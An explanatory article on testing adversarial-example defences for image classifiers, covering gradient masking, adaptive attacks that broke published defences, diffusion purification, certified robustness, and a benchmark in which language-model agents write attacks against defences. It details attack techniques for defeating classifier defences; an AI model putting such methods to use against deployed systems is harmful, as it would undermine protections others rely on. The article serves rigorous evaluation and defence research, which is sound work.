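The boundary attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the defence misclassifies, then moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original image. PGD with better settings had already removed 41 of the 48 points, and the boundary attack removed the remaining seven.

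### A logarithm too many

Another defence is based on error-correcting codes. It assigns each class a codeword of zeros and ones, and several networks each predict one digit. The defence then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. If an attacker flips one digit, the remaining digits should still identify the right class. The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% against perturbations of up to 0.031.

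The defence's inventors also reported almost 40% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, so the attack must have been failing. But they took the decline in accuracy at large budgets as evidence that they had not masked the gradients.

The cause was rounding in the code. Each network's output z passed through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm and applied a softmax, which takes an exponential, and the attack's cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. A logarithm and an exponential cancel mathematically, but rounding between them can destroy the gradient. For example, when z = 20, the sigmoid is 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The slope of a sigmoid with output s is s(1 − s), so the computed slope is zero.

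Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm from the attacked copy and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss from the CW attack. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five starts per class, and counted a success at any point in the search. This reduced accuracy to below 5%. Most of the drop came from changing the loss and the numerically unstable steps, whereas the same loss with a longer search was enough to break the first defence.

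### Losses that reward the wrong thing

A search can also maximise its loss without fooling the defence. One of the thirteen, asymmetrical adversarial training, has a detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The paper that proposed it used an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 2 and the best wrong class scores 1. A change that adds 3 to both scores raises the attack's loss from 1 to 4, but the defence still picks the correct class, by 5 to 4.

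Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. They replaced it with the gap between the score of a chosen wrong class and the highest other score, and tried every wrong class as the target. The defence can also reject suspicious inputs. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

Detectors encourage a related mistake. A defence called The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an input and flags it if the logits shift in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce unusually confident mistakes, and the CW attack produces mistakes unusually close to a boundary, so the detector can notice both. An attacker can aim between them by copying the logits of an ordinary image x_t from another class:

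minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

Here z(x′) is the list of logits for the attacked image. The detector's inventors had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255. With this loss, the classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

Averaging helps an attacker only if they average the right quantity. Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the resulting logits. Its inventors tested it by averaging the finished perturbations from several ineffective PGD attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole blending step, and accuracy fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%. Without the defence, the network scored 42.5%, so blending had added almost no robustness.

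The output of the k-winners-take-all defence jumps abruptly, so the tailored attack averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. A single gradient describes the loss only within a tiny region, but the average shows which way the loss rises over a wider area. The attack cut accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack had left it at 18.50%.

None of these changes alone would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues give an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They therefore treat an attack that worked on an earlier defence as a sanity check at most. Researchers have since re-evaluated defences for language models in a similar way.

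### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lower accuracy on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised the paper's figures to about 78% and 51%.

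The defence gives a network several copies of the image at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, each with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. It also reads a prediction from each of several intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves earlier layers still seeing a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. Suppose three layers give these logits:

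| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C, fooled by an attack | 0 | 20 |

A plain average gives 2.3 for dog and 7.7 for car, so one fooled layer decides the answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which leaves (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score in each class, which is 0 for both. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking score for each class, here the median, which is 0 for dog and −1 for car, so the answer is dog.

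This protects against one overconfident layer, but it also makes adversarial examples harder to search for, because the layer that supplies the chosen score can change whenever the image does. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. It is an advantage only if adversarial examples become rarer and not just harder to find.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked it at 8/255. Their main technique was to attack a version with CrossMax replaced by a plain average, then transfer the resulting adversarial examples to the real defence.

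| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + margin loss, more averaging and other settings | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 images per dataset. For 11 successes in 100, the 95% interval is about 6% to 19%, which is imprecise but easily rules out 62%.

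A simple check would have shown earlier that the original evaluation's attack could miss adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the same attack. It found one for only 60% of images. The check is a practical version of a question Uesato and colleagues had suggested.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also cited as evidence of robustness that attacking their model from a blank image produces recognisable pictures of the target class. They proposed that a model will be robust if its adversarial changes look meaningful to people. Many robust networks have this property, but so does this defence, which has about 11% accuracy under attack. Meaningful-looking changes are therefore not good evidence of robustness by themselves.

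### A bug in the attack

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the table above gives their corrected results. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

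Fort also tested a stronger, 54-layer version of the defence and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited adaptive attacks. This may well be a real improvement over the released version's 13.6%, but it is still less than half of the 48% in the original paper.

Another objection is that some attacks counted as successes may change what people see in the image too, in which case the model isn't clearly wrong. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the model's answers. Bartoldson and colleagues had already found that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see. But two selected images can't show how often this happens here, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes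 looked meaningful.

### Purifying images with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. As a defence, it adds noise to drown out any adversarial change, then removes the noise before the image goes to an ordinary classifier. In DiffPure, the best-known version, each run is random and the gradient has to pass through a long loop. These two features made earlier defences hard to test.

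*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against diffusion-based purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can exceed a graphics card's memory. Early evaluations therefore took gradients from a substitute process that needed less memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that these gradients differ from the exact ones, and finds that PGD with averaged gradients succeeds more often against purifiers than AutoAttack does.

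A year later, *ADBM* (2024) still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its attack computes the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, which saves memory but takes longer. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this attack reduced the accuracy of a purifier with 100 denoising steps to 45.83%. DiffPure's published accuracy under the randomised version of AutoAttack is 71.29%. The two figures may not describe the same network, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much the better gradients mattered.

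In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) trace the apparent robustness of purifiers to faults in the tests, including inaccurate gradients. They argue that an attack with correct gradients acts on the purifier's diffusion model itself, steering its output towards adversarial images.

The other fault is testing each adversarial image with a single random purification. Suppose an image fools the defence on 30% of runs. One test will probably count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. According to *DiffBreak*, diffusion purification collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submission. Repeated submission matters more for a website's upload filter, which may give an attacker many tries, than for a system that blocks an account after one suspicious image.

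Attacks usually handle a defence's randomness by averaging gradients, but with random purification the average can mislead them. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this a "gradient dilemma". If raising a pixel's value helps the attack on half of the purifications and hurts it on the other half, the average gradient for that pixel is close to zero and the search stalls. Their attack concentrates on the purifications it can fool.

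Defences have also developed. *TARO* (2026) tests purifiers, including its own, against a DiffBreak attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes, which are hard for a denoiser to separate from the picture. Two standard purifiers scored 0.0%, while TARO's stayed substantially more robust. The attack limits how different the image can look rather than how much any pixel can change, so the 0.0% doesn't refute a robustness claim at 8/255. The result also doesn't show that TARO's purifier would withstand an attack designed for it.

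### A 2026 defence and the attacks it has faced

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, propose oscillatory predictive learning, in which the network's internal units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit is an arrow of fixed length that rotates under the influence of the image and of neighbouring arrows, so if a few are disturbed, the others may pull them back into line. Before learning labels, the network is trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. Training takes about 1/358 of the computation used to train the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

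On CIFAR-10, the network scores 86.81% on unmodified images. It starts its oscillators at random, so Habibi and colleagues use the randomised form of AutoAttack, which has two versions of Auto-PGD and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. They ran these attacks at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomised AutoAttack, 20 gradients averaged per step | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 gradients averaged per step | 76.10% |
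| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 network | 70.59% |

The first figure, an average over five trained networks, is higher than the top entry on RobustBench, but the last row shows that the tested network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. Transferred examples fooled the network more often than the direct attacks did, as with thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning, a sign that the direct attacks were weak.

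The gain from the prediction stage looks especially doubtful. The stage raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack (from 64.98% to 76.63%), but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack (from 67.05% to 70.59%). Some of the AutoAttack gain may therefore come from gradients becoming less useful to the attacker.

Habibi and colleagues argue that the gradients are informative, because accuracy falls when PGD runs for longer and because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does worse than the gradient-based attacks. The Square Attack result is weak evidence for a random network. Tramèr and colleagues note that searches without gradients tend to do poorly against randomised defences, since the scores they rely on change from one run to the next.

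The paper reports no attack designed around the oscillators. An obvious one would create adversarial images on a closely related version of the network and transfer them to the original. Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raises accuracy on unmodified images to 92.06% and cuts accuracy under attack to 0.03%, which makes that version a natural candidate. Another version starts its oscillators from a fixed state and scores 76.81% under the same randomised protocol. All four attacks in the standard AutoAttack could run on this version without averaging. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their result.

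### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

Each of these re-evaluations took experts' time. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could do this work comprehensively, they had in mind programs such as AutoAttack, which follow a fixed procedure. An AI agent, by contrast, can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well language models can break such defences. They searched ten years of papers and found 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of them running within a few hours, often because the code relied on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 versions that experts had rewritten in clean, simple code as teaching exercises.

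The agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 changed images within that budget. It counts as successful if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unmodified images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the task into four stages, and their table shows how many of the 51 research defences the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through each one:

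| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a PGD attack | 11 |

The largest drop in success came at the first step, getting untidy research code to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Some failures came from the difficulty of the attacks themselves. When gradients existed but didn't help guide an attack, the agent never found a correct fix.

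The teaching exercises were much easier to break than the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 research defences, according to the main text (a figure caption gives 9). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 research defences. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so agents could be useful for a first pass even if their success rate is low.

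The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports much higher attack success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research defences, and a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These results for 2025 models are a poor guide to what the stronger models of 2026 can do.

A perfect attacker wouldn't reach 100% on this benchmark, because Mądry's released network keeps just over half of its accuracy under the best known attacks. An agent that matched those attacks would still count as having failed against it. Beating an implementation also doesn't definitively show that the original defence is broken, because some implementations are simplified or use settings that the defence's inventors wouldn't have chosen.

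### What the defenders can answer

Inventors of defences can fairly object that their critics test only a particular version. Zhang and colleagues attacked the released code for ensemble everything everywhere, not the larger networks or the adversarially trained ones behind its highest scores, which were not public. Their result is weak evidence of how an adversarially trained version would perform. But when outsiders can't test a claim of robustness, the only evidence for it comes from the inventors' own attacks.

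Long computing times hinder both defenders and attackers. One version of ME-Net takes about a second to reconstruct the deleted pixels of each image. Combining it with adversarial training would have taken around ten years of processor time, so Tramèr and colleagues left that combination untested. Another defence runs an attack on every input, and a simple search for an image that would pass its checks took several minutes. With a binary search instead, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections. A slow defence may deter a real attacker with little money, but cutting an attack short during testing still overstates robust accuracy.

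Some defences keep part of their robustness. The 37% that remained for asymmetrical adversarial training looks genuine, because doubling the number of PGD steps and adding ten restarts removed only about one more percentage point, and the design gives no reason to expect masked gradients. ME-Net fell from 35% to 15% once the attack averaged over its randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier directly, without the reconstruction step, they couldn't get accuracy below 10%. That is unusual for a network trained without adversarial examples, and suggests that training on damaged and reconstructed images helps a little.

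However, neither defence improved on standard adversarial training. Asymmetrical adversarial training did worse. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net kept 32% accuracy, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. This is probably because ME-Net, like thermometer encoding, was trained against a weak attack. ME-Net's training attack did not average over the defence's randomness.

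## How should a robustness claim be tested and reported?

Some papers on defences that were later broken contained results that a working attack could not have produced. Thermometer encoding lost more accuracy to transferred adversarial examples than to the direct attack, and the defence using error-correcting codes kept almost 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget large enough to turn every image the same grey. Comparing a few attacks takes little work and catches many failed searches for adversarial examples. It can't show that a search succeeded, so a robustness claim also needs an attack designed for the defence or, where possible, a mathematical proof.

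### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can reach every point that the single step can, and it corrects its direction along the way.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Someone who knows the weights can also run any black-box attack, so extra knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker.
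- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients missed. If 100,000 blind guesses within the budget succeed where a directed search failed, the directions were bad.

They found at least one of these signs in every defence they knew to mask gradients. But a badly configured attack can also produce these signs on a network whose gradients are fine. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained a small neural network to detect intrusions in network traffic records, and found that FGSM beat ten-step PGD. They then varied PGD's step size. The scores below are average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

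| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.724 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.1 | 0.674 |

Ten steps of 0.01 move a value by at most 0.1, while FGSM moves it by the full budget of 0.3. Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame clipping at small budgets, but at budgets up to 0.1 the ten steps are enough to reach the edge of the allowed region. They recommend a step size of the budget divided by the number of steps, which reaches the edge only if every step goes the same way. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses a common and safer rule, 2.5 times that size. For ten steps at a budget of 8/255, this gives steps of 2/255, enough to cross the region from one side to the other.

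Gradient-free attacks are another check for gradient masking, but they can also fail. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA, which estimates a direction from a model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, where its success exposed masked gradients. Its results on the other types are weaker evidence that their gradients were not masked, because SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate and may have been a poor attack.

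Rajhans and Khawarev found a clear failure of this kind on a model built from decision trees, whose output stays constant over small regions and then jumps. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, left average accuracy at 0.98 on a phishing dataset. Square Attack, which searches at random, reduced it to 0.36. Raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 made no difference, so an attack can appear to have converged when it has no useful direction to follow.

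### An invented audit

Suppose a paper claims 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a network that classifies 90% of unmodified images correctly. The paper reports four tests on the same 10,000 images:

| Test | Accuracy | What it reveals | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 62% | An upper bound from a short search | More steps, larger steps, random starts |
| FGSM | 55% | PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 7% of images | A plot of PGD's loss at each step |
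| Transfer from an undefended network | 49% | PGD missed at least 13%, and robust accuracy is at most 49% | PGD starting from the transferred examples |
| PGD, unlimited budget | 30% | The search fails even where success is certain to be possible | A check for zero gradients, then the margin loss |

The paper's own results show that the 62% is too high. Even 49%, the accuracy under the transfer attack, is too high if the other attacks fooled the network on different images. The network classified 90% of the images correctly before any attack. PGD then fooled it on 28% of all images, FGSM on 35% and the transfer attack on 41%. These add up to 104%, which is more than 90%, so the three attacks could between them have fooled the network on every image it first got right. Its accuracy against the three attacks combined is therefore somewhere between 0% and 49%, and the exact figure can be calculated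 from the saved results for each image without running another attack.

The unlimited attack doesn't lower the 49%, because its changes may be larger than 8/255, but it rules out the small budget as the reason for PGD's failures.

The quickest next test is PGD with 100 steps of 2/255 and ten random starts. If accuracy drops below 49% at 8/255, and to 0% with no limit on the perturbation, the original attack settings were probably at fault. If it stays near 62%, the defence is probably masking its gradients. The right attack then uses the margin loss for a saturated softmax, BPDA for rounding, or averaged gradients for randomness. The 49% is a poor estimate of the final accuracy, because on thermometer encoding, BPDA left less than half the accuracy that the transfer attack did.

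### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

Carlini and colleagues begin with a precise threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Without one, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute. A defender may keep a secret, as cryptographers keep keys, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Adding the same random vector to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Fresh randomness for each image is acceptable, provided the attacker knows how the system generates it.

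The attack must also have converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting its success against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps doesn't improve it. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* proposes 1,000 steps as a safe starting point, since any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

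Plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget makes impossible results easy to spot, such as accuracy that rises with the budget or never reaches zero. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a defence can't have a median robust distance of 9 or more.

Releasing code and weights lets outsiders repeat the test. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as they spent evaluating them. The weights should be the ones that produced the published figures, because a model from another training run may behave differently.

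Researchers should run an adaptive attack last, once the defence is final. Athalye and colleagues compare it to a test set, because a designer who adjusts a defence until one attack fails has shown only that this attack fails. In a talk on the same work, Carlini said the purpose of an evaluation is to try to show that the defence is wrong, and fail. A new attack also needs testing, for example on a network deliberately made vulnerable.

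Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the checklist, but running AutoAttack doesn't replace an adaptive attack.

### How much do PGD's settings matter?

The choice of budget can hide a large difference between networks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on PGD examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, using a budget of 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for the other. Durgule then tested both with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts.

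| Training budget | Unmodified images | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The networks are 2 points apart at 0.1 and 60 points apart at 0.2. A paper that tested only at 0.1 would have presented them as nearly equal.

Durgule also recorded the loss along each attack's path. The final average losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but these come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies are also close. The comparison therefore doesn't support Durgule's conclusion that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The gradients are more informative. Early in the attack, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the other, which was slightly more robust. Steadier gradients therefore did not indicate greater robustness, at least in this one small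 architecture.

The number of attack steps matters more for some defences than for others. When *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) increased the steps from 10 to as many as 500, the accuracy of two earlier training methods, MART and UIAT, fell sharply, while that of the paper's own method stayed fairly stable.

Adding restarts to an attack often doesn't change which models look more robust. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), 20 networks kept almost the same order whether PGD used one start or five, with a rank correlation above 0.97. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts made attacks more successful but didn't change which type of model was more fragile. A short attack may be enough to rank similar networks, unless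 some of them mask their gradients, but it isn't enough to establish how robust any one of them is.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no change to an image within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack can only give an upper bound.

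Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by putting an image to a vote. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, and let an ordinary classifier f label each copy. The smoothed classifier g answers with the most common label. If the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, then g gives the same answer for every L2 change smaller than

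R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 90% of the time. In the simplest case, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes, R is 0.32.

The proof rests on overlap. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly coincide, so the vote can't change much, whatever f is. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that f, the top class's share falls to

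Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.25 lowers the share from 90% to 61%. A change of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the answer could flip. The argument doesn't use the gradients of f, so gradient masking can't invalidate it.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculate a lower bound on p_A, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is wrong. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Because the sample is finite, R can't exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. For ordinary predictions, g uses fewer samples and abstains when the top two labels are nearly tied, so an attacker may be able to make it abstain with a change slightly smaller than R.

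With randomized smoothing, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) has since made certification almost ten times faster by calculating much of the noise's effect instead of sampling it.

Another approach avoids sampling and its errors by limiting how fast the network's output can change. If an L2 change of size d can shift the margin between two classes by at most K·d, a margin of m guarantees a radius of m/K. The bound K for a network is the product of its layers' bounds, so overestimating each of ten layers' bounds by 10% makes K 2.6 times too large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the bound tight with layers that preserve distances. It scaled such networks to between one and two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8%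 at a radius of 1. This approach requires a special architecture, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

### Bounds from both sides

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and an attack on the same model gives an upper bound. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, report both for two CIFAR-10 models. One uses smoothing, and the other uses CROWN-IBP, which calculates the range of values each layer could take. They report attack success as a share of the correctly classified images, so the last column shows the equivalent accuracy over all images.

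| Model | Budget | Unmodified images | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | L2, 0.25 | 74.4% | 66.1% | 68.9% |
| CROWN-IBP | L-infinity, 8/255 | 35.9% | 25.8% | 30.6% |

The smoothed model's robust accuracy is therefore between about 66% and 69%. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure, and a tighter proof could raise the lower one. In the same study, a network with standard adversarial training had 49.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. That is almost twice the accuracy CROWN-IBP could certify, but no proof guarantees it.

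The conversion in the last column is easy to forget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds gaps of up to 30 points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and attributes them to a cautious statistical bound. But it measures accuracy under attack only on inputs the model originally classified correctly, and certified accuracy on all inputs, so part of the gap comes from the different denominators. It also used a transfer attack, which may have been weak.

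Confusing the distance measures leads to a bigger mistake. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 79.78% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 8/255. That accuracy is higher than any on the RobustBench leaderboard for 8/255, but the leaderboard uses L-infinity, and an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can make changes about 55 times as large in L2.

Attacking a certified model is still useful because it can reveal errors in the proof or the code. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy next to certified accuracy, and AutoAttack accuracy can be lower only if there is such an error. Jung and Szyller looked for adversarial examples inside certified regions and found none, but they cite earlier work in which numerical errors made certificates invalid.

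Their main experiment shows that some images can have a much smaller certified radius than the average suggests. They gave 1% of the training images a plausible wrong label and selected images that seemed close to a class boundary. After training, these images had an average certified radius of 0.06 under smoothing, compared with 0.45 for ordinary images. Low values were likely given how the images were selected, so they don't show that the overall average is wrong, but someone who depends on the weakest cases needs the whole distribution. A certificate also covers only the images that have been certified.

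### Are white-box tests too pessimistic?

Many deployed models return only a label, and their owners can limit the number of queries. Few attackers will have the weights, so accuracy under white-box attack probably understates how well such a system would do in practice. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test should depend on its purpose, so a spam filter that attackers can't inspect needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

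But a black-box figure depends heavily on which attacks the tester tried. For example, the cascade network's advantage under transfer attacks disappeared when the source and target networks were swapped. White-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. Details kept secret from attackers can also leak, and Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training method.

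The objection is right about the risk to a particular system, but it is a poor reason to report a higher robust accuracy for the network, since the extra protection comes from the secrecy and the query limit. An owner who relies on those should say so openly and test whether they hold.

### Is a pixel budget the right thing to measure?

A network can do well at one budget and remain fragile in every other respect. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the models that *MultiRobustBench* tested under many types of attack did worse than random guessing in the worst case, even where their average performance had improved. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues said the fixed-budget definition of an adversarial example is easy to formalise but "not complete".

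The main argument for keeping a fixed perturbation budget is that it makes robustness claims easy to check. It gives a number that one researcher can prove a bound on and another can refute, while defining adversarial examples as "inputs crafted to fool a model" does not. For images, a fixed budget is also a reasonable minimum test.

Outside images, a fixed budget for changes to the input is a less reliable minimum test of robustness. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that the number of packets in a network traffic record limits the number of bytes. An attack that changes each value separately can produce a record that no real connection could generate, so its success doesn't prove that a real intruder would succeed. For malware, the budget can be too strict, because an attacker can rewrite most of a program as long as it still works.

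For defences that claim general robustness on images, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing with rotations, shifts, common image damage and increasing amounts of random noise. A tester can try a full grid of rotations and shifts without computing gradients, so masked gradients can't hide a failure in this test.
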